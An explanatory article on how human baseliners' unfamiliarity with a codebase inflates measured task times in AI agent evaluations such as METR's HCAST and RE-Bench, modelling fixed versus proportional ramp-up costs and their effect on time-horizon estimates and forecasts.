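# Codebase familiarity and onboarding costs in human baselines for ML research tasks

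## What does a human baseline measure, and what does the baseliner not know?

Machine learning (ML) research is, from day to day, mostly work on code. A researcher changes a training script, runs it, looks at what came out and changes it again. AI developers and outside evaluators now test how much of this work an AI agent can do, an agent being an AI model with tools that let it run commands and edit files by itself. To make sense of the results, evaluators sometimes recruit skilled people to attempt the same tasks. A recorded human attempt of this kind is a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. (ML researchers also use "baseline" for an existing method that a new one has to beat. Here the word always means the human attempt.)

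Baseliners usually have the professional skills for the task but have never seen the code or the machine they will be using. A working researcher may have spent months on the project before starting on the same kind of problem. A claim that an agent matches "a human expert" on a research task is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two the evaluators had in mind.

### What the task looks like

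*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks used at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI agents. Most come from the HCAST suite, which covers software engineering, ML, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each HCAST task has instructions ranging from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, starter resources (typically code, data and documentation), and a program that scores the finished work between 0 and 1.

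RE-Bench, another suite in the same study, comes closer to research. It has seven tasks in ML research engineering. In one, the baseliner has to make a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) run as fast as possible without changing the script's behaviour. The score is the logarithm of the time the new script needs for 1,000 examples. In another, the designers have scrambled a model's embeddings, the table that turns each fragment of text into numbers, and the baseliner tries to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. The score is log(loss − 1.5), where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a test set of web text, so a small improvement counts for more as the loss gets closer to 1.5. Some of the other tasks involve writing new code rather than repairing old code, such as a routine that computes running totals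 on a GPU, the type of processor on which most ML training runs.

Other evaluations provide more or less starting material. *FML-bench* (2026) has 18 tasks built on public research codebases, and each comes with a description, the initial code, its current results and a list of editable files. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides no code. The candidate gets a published ML paper with some clarifications and has to write software from scratch that reproduces the paper's results.

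Human baselines make a model's raw score easier to interpret. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the largest speed-up that still passes the correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A reader who has never optimised training code cannot tell from these scores whether 3-fold was already good. For comparison, Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. This helps a great deal, but it also raises the question of how much familiarity with the code matters, since a researcher who had written the training code would know where the slow parts were before starting.

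*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other AI agents, describes non-AI baselines as rare in tests of agents, and its own comparison uses two people per task. Such baselines are rare partly because they take so much of skilled people's time. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours.

### Two designs

An evaluator can fix the result and record the time, or fix the time and record the result.

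HCAST follows the first design. The baseliner works towards a target score, and the evaluators record how long it takes to reach it. According to Kwa and colleagues, baseliners worked in the same software environment as the agents, with their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. The researchers dropped failed attempts and those with irregularities, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, which left 286 of roughly 460. Where several people had succeeded at a task, its official length is the geometric mean of their times (for two people, the square root of the product). One very slow attempt raises this figure less than it would raise an ordinary average, and METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

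RE-Bench follows the second approach. Baseliners from the same pool were told to get the best score they could in eight hours. Every RE-Bench task therefore counts as eight hours long, and an agent has to reach the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on it. These baseliners could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues caution that the human scores may be too high.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more recent example of a fixed time budget (the working time that a human or an agent is allowed). Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on a single high-end GPU or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best attempt on each task as the human baseline. RE-Bench uses the average, which is easier to beat, so the same agent could beat the average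 but fall short of the best attempt.

Unfamiliarity with the code also affects the results of the two designs differently. Suppose a baseliner spends her first hour finding her way around the code. On an HCAST task, that hour is included in her recorded time, so the task looks an hour longer. On a RE-Bench task, the official length stays at eight hours, but she has only seven left to raise the score.

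Timing people until they reach a target gets expensive as tasks get longer. When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

METR uses these human times, measured or estimated, to calculate its best-known statistic, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which it predicts that a given agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, though people often take it for that. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every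 two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Agents have since reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

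An agent's time horizon is thus measured in human hours. Anything that slows the baseliners down increases the measured length of the tasks, and an agent that succeeds at those tasks gets a longer horizon.

### Five things a baseliner may not know

There are at least five kinds of unfamiliarity, though people often speak of them as one. An evaluator can address some much more easily than others.

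A baseliner starts out not knowing the task's format or the rules for submitting an answer. PaperBench requires a script named reproduce.sh at the top level of the submitted files. A submission without it gets zero on every requirement that concerns running the code or matching the paper's results, however good the science. On HCAST, submitting an answer too early is one of the few single mistakes that can make an attempt fail. Learning all this takes time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

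The baseliner also has to log in to a remote computer, get the GPU working and find out where the data is stored. In a large laboratory, the computer may be a shared cluster with its own rules for queueing jobs. Starace and colleagues kept the instructions for their human participants as close as possible to those for the agents, but added details on how to set up the virtual machine with its GPU.

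The most obvious thing a baseliner does not know is the codebase. A newcomer does not know which file holds the function that matters, or what will break if she changes it. How much this matters depends on the task. FML-bench lists the editable files, which narrows the search. PaperBench participants have no inherited code to learn, but they have to understand a research paper before they can write any. In TasteVal, the human expert describes an experiment without ever touching the code, and an AI model writes and runs it.

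Knowledge of methods and tools is a separate matter, because people carry it from one project to the next. When METR asked baseliners to fix issues in one of its own internal repositories, they often got stuck on things that the staff used every day. Kwa and colleagues quote two of their questions, "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a program for tracking versions of data, and bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling. The "again" suggests that this person had once learned the method and needed to look it up, just as others in the recordings had to remind themselves how to do port forwarding, a routine networking chore.

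Finally, the baseliner doesn't know the project's history or priorities. An insider remembers which ideas the team has already tried and why they failed. She also knows what the result is for, and so how much polish it needs. An evaluation task is simpler than a job in one way, because a scoring rule replaces most of the priorities, but it seldom includes a substitute for the history.

An insider on an ordinary working day already knows the machine, the codebase, and the project's tools and history, except for anything that has changed. But the task format is part of the evaluation, so even the project's maintainer would have to learn it if METR hired her as a baseliner, while a contractor who had done ten METR tasks would already be familiar with it.

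### Context

METR calls what the insider has "context", a narrower category than the list above. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use to complete a task but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. In their example, the maintainer of a software package has to fix a bug. She may guess at the cause from past bugs in the same package, and she finds the faulty code quickly because she knows the codebase well. She also knows her organisation's priorities, so she can decide whether to apply a quick patch or a more thorough fix.

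That example involves knowledge of the project's codebase, history and priorities. Knowing how to bootstrap would not count as context, because most outside experts in data analysis know how, and a baseliner who has to look it up lacks expertise. An evaluator can fix a lack of expertise by recruiting someone better matched to the task, but can't fix a lack of context by recruiting outside the project, because outsiders don't remember its past bugs.

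Evaluators can choose tasks on which context matters little. METR describes these low-context tasks as isolated and not requiring prior knowledge of a codebase. On a high-context task, prior knowledge of the project helps a lot. Kwa and colleagues' suites are low-context by design. Each task isolates a piece of work that a person can reliably finish within a time limit, so it usually requires far less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project.

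Even so, METR does not treat its human times as those of an insider. It thinks they probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs know so much more about it. METR suggests reading a "two-hour task" as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. This seems right to a first approximation, but the typical new hire may be less able than the people METR pays. Its baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think that they are likely much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the measured times, while their lack of context lengthens them. (Top engineers, such as those at the leading AI laboratories, would be faster still, according to METR's note on limitations.)

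Either effect can be the larger one, depending on the task. On METR's internal repository, where nobody had chosen the issues to suit outsiders, lack of context mattered far more than skill, and the baseliners took many times longer than the staff.

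## How much does it cost to be new to a codebase?

Outside contractors took between 5 and 19 times as long as METR's own staff to fix the same problems in one of its internal repositories. Kwa and colleagues report this in an appendix, as part of a small experiment that yielded only four usable pairs of times. Four pairs can't establish much. But the experiment compares newcomers with insiders on the same work, which none of the field studies of programmers discussed below does, and the numbers give some idea of how ramp-up time behaves as tasks get longer. (Ramp-up time is the time a newcomer spends learning the code, the machines and the task format before she can work at full speed.)

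### METR's internal issues

The researchers took five recent issues (entries in a project's list of things to fix or add) that METR's staff resolved in the repository as part of their real work. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks in total. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside baseliners attempt the same work.

The maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as if they were reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to shared code that a colleague checks before merging). A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite.

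The last two columns of the table are arithmetic on the published times.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Baseliner (minutes) | Baseliner's score | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.65 | 93 |
| 9, first job | 235 | none | none | – | – |
| 9, second job | 5 | 69 (slight variant of the issue) | 1.0 | 13.8 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | none | none | – | – |
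| 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

Issue 11, the easiest one for the maintainers, involved writing simple comments in ten Python files. The maintainers finished in under five minutes, while the baseliner needed more than an hour and a half. Typing the comments takes little time, so most of the baseliner's time must have gone on working out what the files did or what the maintainers wanted the comments to say.

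Issue 1 consisted of an error message about a failed step in the data pipeline. The program could not find the path of an image it was supposed to save. The message has the form that DVC, the data-versioning program, prints when a step fails. Kwa and colleagues do not say which issue prompted the question "what is DVC?", but someone who had to ask it would have had trouble understanding this message.

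The text of issue 8 was even shorter: the hierarchical bootstrapping did not reweight runs. A maintainer who had worked on the analysis would know at once what this meant. A newcomer had to work out what the program was resampling, which weights were missing and where in the code they belonged, and perhaps look up bootstrapping as well. The baseliner spent nearly two hours on it and submitted something that the maintainers would not have merged without changes. Kwa and colleagues use this issue as their example of how knowing a codebase can speed people up. It's an odd choice, since it has the smallest ratio of the four and depends on a statistical method that an outsider might not know.

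### A fixed cost or a multiple?

Kwa and colleagues summarise the result as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times, but the newcomers seem to have needed a roughly fixed amount of extra time. They took 64 to 93 minutes longer than insiders, whether the job took an insider five minutes or twenty, while the ratios ranged from 5.65 to 18.6. If the slowdown were instead proportional to the length of the task, a newcomer would need at least a working week for something an insider does in a day.

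For long tasks, it matters a lot whether being new adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies it. The first job in issue 9 took the maintainers 235 minutes and has no baseliner time. A baseliner would have needed a little over five hours if being new adds about 80 minutes, the average of the four pairs, but between 22 and 73 hours if it multiplies the time by 5.65 to 18.6. A single baseline on that issue would have mostly settled the question.

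The two kinds of cost can also occur together:

newcomer's time = F + m × insider's time

Here F is the fixed amount of time added for a newcomer, and m is the factor by which the newcomer remains slower after that. If the delay were entirely fixed, m would be 1, and if it were entirely proportional, F would be 0. The best-fitting straight line through the four pairs gives an F of about 70 minutes and an m of about 2.1, so the estimated newcomer time for the 235-minute issue is about nine and a half hours.

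That line is poorly supported. The maintainers took five minutes on three of the four issues, so the data contain only two task lengths, and the value of m depends entirely on issue 8. Chance alone could explain that value, because the baseliners' times on the three five-minute issues differ by up to 24 minutes, and the time on issue 8 is only 32 minutes above their average.

Issue 8 is also the one with the poor solution. The baseliner stopped at 113 minutes with work that the maintainers would have sent back, so a mergeable solution would have taken longer. To match the average of the other three ratios, about 16, the baseliner would have had to spend about 324 minutes in total, another three and a half hours. But the grade of 0.25 means that the solution lacked only minor changes, which even a newcomer should manage in much less time. Correcting for quality therefore probably raises m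 somewhat, but not enough to make the constant multiple plausible.

Because the maintainers' times are so short, small errors in them also change the ratios a lot. If issue 11 took a maintainer three minutes instead of five, the ratio would rise from 18.6 to 31, while the extra time would rise only from 88 minutes to 90. Some of the variation in the ratios may therefore come from rounding, which slightly weakens the case against a constant multiple. But rounding cannot explain all of it. For the ratios on the five-minute issues to fall to 5.65, the maintainers would have to have taken between 12 and 16 minutes on each.

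One of the four baseliner times comes from a slight variant of the issue, and the table doesn't show whether the variant was easier or harder. Two issues have no baseliner time. If baseliners tried these and gave up, the four remaining pairs understate how much being new to the codebase slows people down, especially as one of the missing issues is by far the longest.

The biggest weakness is that the maintainers differed from the baseliners in more than familiarity with the code. They used DVC and bootstrapping regularly. They may have been better programmers, or may have already had a good idea of the cause before they started the fix. They also judged the results, so they knew what an acceptable solution looked like. The 64 to 93 minutes include the effects of all these differences, and having the baseliner spend a day reading the repository would remove only the part that concerns the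 maintainers' preferences.

Timing the same baseliner on several issues in a row would separate these causes better. If her first issue took 80 minutes longer than it took an insider and her fourth took only 10 minutes longer, most of the extra time on the first would be ramp-up. If the gap stayed at 80 minutes, she would lack something that a few hours in the repository do not teach. METR's table does not identify the baseliners, so the published numbers do not allow this comparison.

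Kwa and colleagues also tried both contractors and maintainers as graders. The contractors averaged 8 minutes per solution and the maintainers 3.5, a ratio of about 2.3. It makes sense that the ratio is so much smaller here, because a grader only has to understand a finished change, and anyone who grades several solutions to the same issue has to learn the background only once. The contractors also agreed less with each other, which is hard to express in minutes. Scores from different contractors correlated at 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for different maintainers.

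### The check on SWE-bench Verified

METR has a second set of times, from code that its staff did not write. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects, such as the plotting library matplotlib and the web framework Django. Its designers removed issues that were badly specified or that a program could not check. They had annotators sort the issues by how long a fix should take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. The estimates were for an "engineer who has had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase".

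METR tested these estimates on its own baseliners, who had not had those few hours. On four issues estimated to take under 15 minutes, the baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two issues estimated to take one to four hours, they took between two and three hours.

Kwa and colleagues estimate the time for each group as the geometric mean of its limits, which is 3.9 minutes for the shortest group and 120 minutes for the one-to-four-hour group. The baseliners averaged 32.9 and 131.6 minutes, so they took more than eight times as long as estimated on the short issues and about 10% longer on the long ones. If they had been as slow relative to the estimate on the long issues as on the short ones, they would have needed almost 17 hours.

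These six tasks are better evidence against a constant multiple than the internal issues, because their lengths vary much more. But six is a small sample, and the comparison is with a guess about an imaginary engineer. Annotators who see a finished fix of two or three lines may underestimate how long anyone would need to find it. If they do this mainly with small fixes, the same pattern would appear even if familiarity had no effect.

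The 8-minute result also counts against the idea that being new to a codebase adds a fixed amount of time. That baseliner was new to the codebase and still finished within the annotators' limit, so unfamiliarity does not add an hour to every issue. Presumably some problems are visible in the file that the issue mentions, while others require knowing how several parts of the program fit together. The added time then depends on how much of the codebase the newcomer has to learn for the task, and it is fixed only in the sense that it does not grow in proportion to the task's length.

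If the estimates are right, a few hours of familiarisation would have saved the baseliners about 40 minutes on the average short issue. Someone who spent three hours learning the code would make up that time after four or five such issues. An employee will handle far more than five issues in the same repository, so the preparation adds little time to each one. A baseliner who attempts one task and leaves has no later issues to spread the time over, so all of it counts towards a single measurement.

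### Where the time goes

In METR's 50 recordings, the instructions and submission rules took up to three-quarters of the time on short tasks. Those tasks lasted only 5 to 15 minutes, so this comes to about eleven minutes at most. The task format can therefore take up most of a short baseline, but it could hardly explain an extra 64 to 93 minutes, and it would be negligible on a task of several hours.

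Kwa and colleagues also found in the recordings that baseliners spent more than 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. This time might grow with the task. If the share stayed the same, it would take up more than two hours of an eight-hour task. But people working on their own projects also have to look things up, so we would need a similar breakdown for them to find out how much of this time is due to being new.

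Software engineering researchers have collected such breakdowns for decades in studies of program comprehension. In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues tracked the computer activity of programmers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two working weeks. After exclusions, they had 3,148 hours from 78 professionals on seven projects. Tracking software logged what people did in their code editors, browsers and documents, and the researchers sorted the time into navigation, editing, comprehension and other activities. Comprehension included reading code, examining a program's output and reading web tutorials.

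Comprehension took up 58% of the working time. Almost half of that was in web browsers, a third in code editors and the rest in documents. The people studied were doing their ordinary jobs on their own projects. So when a baseliner spends half her time reading, this alone doesn't show that unfamiliarity has slowed her down, because an insider might have done the same.

Other estimates of the share of time spent on comprehension differ widely. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment with 10 participants that found 35% and an observational study of 18 developers that found 70%, though three doctoral students supplied more than 85% of the data in the second study. The review *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) reports that developers in the 70% study spent only 5% of their time editing, 14% handling the code editor's windows and menus, and 4% navigating. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software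 Change* (2019) reports a median of 50% over 34 code changes, with wide variation between changes, and notes that hard data are scarce. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. For example, an email about a bug counts as comprehension under Xia and colleagues' definition, but a study that records only the code editor would miss it.

The share also falls with professional experience. In Xia and colleagues' data it was 66% for people with less than three years in the profession, 56% for those with three to five years and 44% for those with more than five. The researchers didn't measure time on the project, so these figures don't show how quickly people learn a particular codebase. They are some evidence that general skill reduces the time needed to understand code, which is another reason not to attribute the whole advantage of METR's maintainers to familiarity.

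One participant in the study had just joined their project team. The tracking software recorded 96 hours of work from this person in two weeks, compared with a median of 37.4, because getting to know the project took many hours a day. Xia and colleagues removed the record as an outlier. That was reasonable for their purposes, but this excluded the study's clearest case of ramp-up, so the 58% probably describes people who had already settled in.

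The researchers also interviewed ten of the developers about what made comprehension slow. Five mentioned unfamiliarity with the business logic, meaning the rules of the business the software serves, and one of them called this very common among people who had just joined a project. Nine complained of missing or unclear documentation. In the recorded data, one developer spent more than two hours on a requirements document because its description of how a fund should be transferred was too short. Two interviewees who had led rebuilds of old systems with few or no documents said their developers spent more than 90% of their time on comprehension.

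METR's issue 11 looks like this last case. If the baseliner needed the same five minutes for the comments themselves as the maintainers did, the other 88 minutes, about 95% of the total, went on learning what the maintainers already knew. A newcomer doing a small job in unfamiliar code spends almost all her time as these developers did with undocumented old systems.

### New hires need weeks or months

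Companies measure ramp-up in weeks or months, while METR's baseliners lost about an hour. Kwa and colleagues themselves estimate that new hires begin to finish onboarding and create economic value after about a month, and they cite a range from a few weeks to more than a year. Based on interviews with people in software teams, *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) concludes that an organisation should expect to support a new member for around three months.

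These figures are compatible with METR's, because a new hire has to learn much more. A baseliner needs to understand only the part of the codebase that bears on one issue, while a new hire has to become useful on whatever comes up next. *GazePrinter* (2026), which tests a tool that shows newcomers where experts looked in the code, includes an interview question about how long it takes to understand a codebase. Of the twelve people who gave a time, eight answered in minutes and four in weeks. Some of the participants were still learning to program and had worked only with small projects. But the answers also depended on the size of the codebase, and some participants wanted an overview while others wanted to understand the code well enough to change it.

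An employer's onboarding period also includes time not spent learning. *EngThrive* (2026) describes a set of measures for engineering organisations, including the time until a new hire's first pull request. This is calendar time, so it presumably includes waiting for accounts and permissions as well as training sessions and meetings. An organisation of about 4,000 developers tried to game the measure by giving new hires a trivial first task. The time to the first pull request predictably fell, by 30%. Unexpectedly, these new hires also submitted 23% more pull requests over their first twelve months than a control group.

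In interviews, the new hires said the first pull request helped mainly because they had set up their machines and learned the team's tools, procedures and vocabulary in the process, and that the code itself hardly mattered. The 23% may overstate the benefit, because a count of pull requests is a crude measure of productivity (people who start with small pull requests may keep making small ones). The new hires' explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that much of a newcomer's extra time goes to setup and learning that she has to do only once and could do through almost any task.

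*EngThrive* also describes FirstMate, an AI onboarding tool that reduced the time to the first pull request by 65% without making the first task easier. The tool automated machine set-up, documentation search and initial orientation in the codebase, which had delayed new hires by days or weeks. If the figure is right, those chores accounted for at least about two-thirds of the delay, since the tool probably did not eliminate them completely.

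A METR baseliner doesn't have most of these chores, because she receives a prepared machine and instructions that refer her to the files and documents she needs. A new hire's first weeks would therefore greatly overstate the time a baseliner loses on a single task. They better indicate how much work an insider has already put in before anyone starts timing her.

Tools like FirstMate may also be shortening the time newcomers need to learn a codebase. *GazePrinter* asked 34 participants what they used to understand programs, and AI was the most common answer, at 57.5%, ahead of Google at 35%. Programmers who can ask an AI model where a function is and what it does may find their way around faster than the HCAST baseliners, whose use of AI tools METR restricted. If so, the recorded times may overstate ramp-up for newcomers who use such tools. Insiders use them too, but they have less to ask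 about, so the gap between insiders and newcomers would probably narrow.

### Insiders forget

Insiders have to work to stay familiar with a codebase. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues invited 722 developers from ten open-source projects to name a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rate how well they still knew it. The researchers kept 60 of the 78 replies, excluding people who, for example, were badly wrong about the file's length or when they had last edited it. They then compared the ratings with the projects' records of who changed what and when.

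To describe the loss, the researchers borrowed a formula from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of the original familiarity that remains after t days, and s is the strength of the memory, so a larger s means slower forgetting. For the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the median s was 65. At that value, half the familiarity is gone after about 45 days and three-quarters after about 90. When the researchers asked all 60 developers directly how long it took to forget half of a file, the median answer was 30 days and the average was 40.

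People were more familiar with a file if they had edited it on more days (a correlation of 0.67) or had written a larger share of its code (0.55). Krüger and colleagues were surprised to find that how closely people followed other developers' changes to the file made no difference, which suggests that people have to work on code themselves to stay familiar with it.

All these numbers are self-ratings of familiarity, so they don't measure how quickly someone can fix a file. The curve's good fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers calculated s from the same answers they then compared with the curve. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) argues that studies based on project records cannot control for many possible confounders. It proposes an experiment in which two groups see the same code at different intervals.

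Even with these reservations, the result matters for any comparison with insiders. METR timed its maintainers on recent issues in a repository they were actively using, so they were probably near their peak familiarity with it. The same people would presumably have taken longer after six months on another project. If an evaluator recruits whoever originally wrote the code a year after she last worked on it, she may also need time to ramp up, though surely less than a stranger would.

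### From business software to ML research

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ML research, partly because the programmers Xia and colleagues studied wrote Java and C# for corporate clients. Levy and Feitelson point out in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* that the academic literature deals mainly with short snippets of code, and they argue that understanding a whole system is a different activity. A newcomer to a research project has to do some of both, and studies of snippets are of little help in predicting how long it will take to understand the whole system.

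METR's internal repository is the closest to research code in this evidence. It holds a Python pipeline for analyzing data from AI evaluations, and the issues concerned plots, comments and statistics. An analysis script can usually be rerun in seconds or minutes, so a newcomer who misunderstands something soon finds out. But if a training run takes an hour on a GPU, a wrong guess about what a setting does can waste an hour, and a newcomer makes more wrong guesses than the person who chose the setting. On a shared cluster, she may also have to wait in a queue before the run starts.

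Xia and colleagues also found that comprehension took a larger share of the time on projects with more third-party libraries. The correlation was 0.88, though across only seven projects. ML code depends heavily on such libraries, which might make it take longer to understand. But an experienced ML engineer already knows the main ones, so she might find an unfamiliar training script easier to read than code for a bank's rules on moving money between funds.

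None of the comparisons above between newcomers and insiders involves training code or a shared GPU cluster. For a small job with quick feedback, an hour or so is a reasonable first guess at the extra time a newcomer needs. For a research task with slow training runs, that is probably too low, unless the evaluators have cut the code down to a few files and set up the machine.

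## How does ramp-up time change a human score?

A simple model shows how much ramp-up changes a measured time. It is only an illustration. Take the formula used above for METR's internal issues and set m to 1, so that a newcomer works as fast as an insider once she has settled in:

newcomer's time = c + w

Here w is the time an insider needs, and c, the ramp-up time, replaces F. If c is 80 minutes, the average gap on those issues, a job that takes an insider 20 minutes takes a newcomer 100 minutes, five times as long. A job that takes an insider eight hours takes the newcomer 9 hours 20 minutes, only 1.17 times as long. If newcomers instead took ten times as long on everything, the same two jobs would take 200 minutes and 80 hours.

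| Insider's time | Newcomer's time with c = 80 minutes | Ratio | Newcomer's time at ten times the insider's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 h 25 min | 17 | 50 min |
| 20 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 5 | 3 h 20 min |
| 1 hour | 2 h 20 min | 2.3 | 10 h |
| 8 hours | 9 h 20 min | 1.17 | 80 h |
| 40 hours | 41 h 20 min | 1.03 | 400 h |

An evaluator who collected only long baselines would probably never notice a fixed ramp-up time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated how much baseline times vary by comparing people who completed the same task. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which METR approximated with the geometric mean. With that much variation, a single baseline would usually reveal a fivefold slowdown on a 20-minute job. The evaluator would need around 100 baselines to distinguish a 1.17-fold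 slowdown from chance on an eight-hour job, even if she knew the insider's time exactly.

### When the time budget is fixed

With a fixed time budget, the effect of ramp-up on a score depends on how much of the budget it takes. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours before she can make progress on a research task. If the budget is two hours, she has no time left to improve the starting code, so her score is whatever that code gets. The same ramp-up takes 25% of an eight-hour budget and about 6% of a 32-hour one.

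A newcomer who is ten times slower than an insider throughout a task loses 90% of whatever time she is given. She does in eight hours what an insider does in 48 minutes, and in 32 hours what an insider does in a little over three. Giving people more time therefore works well when ramp-up takes a fixed number of hours, but helps much less when they are slower by a constant factor.

How many points a newcomer loses to ramp-up depends on the task. If each training run takes two hours, a newcomer who starts two hours late completes three runs in an eight-hour day instead of four. The missing run hardly matters if the first two bring nearly all the improvement. But if the score is still rising at the end of the day, she may lose a quarter of what she would have gained.

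Lower human scores also make it easier for agents to pass. If the RE-Bench baseliners lost two hours to ramp-up, an agent only has to reach the score that insiders would get in six hours, but METR still counts the task as eight hours long. An HCAST task that took an insider six hours and a newcomer eight would also be rated at eight hours, so ramp-up has the same effect on the time horizon in both designs.

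### From task times to the time horizon

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit the following formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 when x is 0. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), so an agent with a 100-minute horizon has a two-thirds chance of completing a 50-minute task and a one-third chance of completing a 200-minute one.

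METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's successes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a large family doesn't dominate the result. Human time enters the calculation only through t.

If the baseliners had taken k times as long on every task and the agent's results had stayed the same, log t would be higher by log k for every task. The best fit would raise log h by the same amount, so the horizon would be k times as long and β would not change. Adding a fixed ramp-up time c to the working time w raises log t more on short tasks than on long ones, but the effect is close to adding c to the horizon. If c is 80 minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an insider 20 minutes gets a horizon of about 100 minutes.

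All this assumes that only w makes a task hard for an agent. If unfamiliar code also makes agents fail, c + w may be the better measure of difficulty.

The same change can make a task slower for humans and easier for an agent. Kwa and colleagues modified an HCAST task in which the baseliner searches for a piece of information in local research documents. They replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones like "my_file", and they no longer said which report contained the answer. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. This is one task with an unusual flaw, but it shows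 how a change that slows people down can lengthen an agent's horizon in two ways, since the task counts as longer and the agent succeeds at it more often.

### Doubling times

Forecasters care more about how fast horizons grow than about any one horizon. Suppose three successive agents have measured horizons of 100, 200 and 400 minutes.

| Measured horizon | Insider's work, if c = 80 minutes | Insider's work, if newcomers are ten times slower |
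|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 200 minutes | 120 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 400 minutes | 320 minutes | 40 minutes |

With a constant multiple, the horizon still doubles from each agent to the next, and only its level changes. With a fixed cost, the amount of insider work grows sixfold and then 2.7-fold. If the agents came out seven months apart, the measured horizon would double every seven months, while the doubling time for insider work would be 2.7 months for the first step and 4.9 for the second. The corrected trend is steeper than the measured one, especially at short horizons, and approaches it as the horizon becomes long compared with c.

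Kwa and colleagues show why an error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the level. They start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and ask when agents will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. If o1's horizon were half as long, agents would need one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the eight doublings would take 4.8 years longer.

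If the measured trend continued unchanged and newcomers took ten times as long as insiders at everything, agents would need 3.3 more doublings, or about two more years, to reach a month of insider work. If ramp-up instead added a fixed 80 minutes, the delay would be two and a half days.

But a forecaster who first converted the past horizons into insider work would get a different answer. In the example, the horizon in insider work grows 16-fold over 14 months, doubling every 3.5 months on average. At that rate, agents go from 320 minutes to a month of insider work in about 17 months, compared with about 33 on the measured trend. Both forecasts use data from the same three agents and assume steady exponential growth, one in newcomer time and the other in insider time. Growth can't be steady in both, and the model doesn't show which assumption is right.

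A fixed ramp-up time can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose horizons in insider work double from 20 minutes to 40, 80, 160 and 320. Adding 80 minutes of ramp-up to each gives measured horizons of 100, 120, 160, 240 and 400 minutes, so the increase per step grows from 20% to 67%. METR's measured trend did speed up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about tenfold a year after the update of January 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to the growing use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and predicts that growth will slow once this takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

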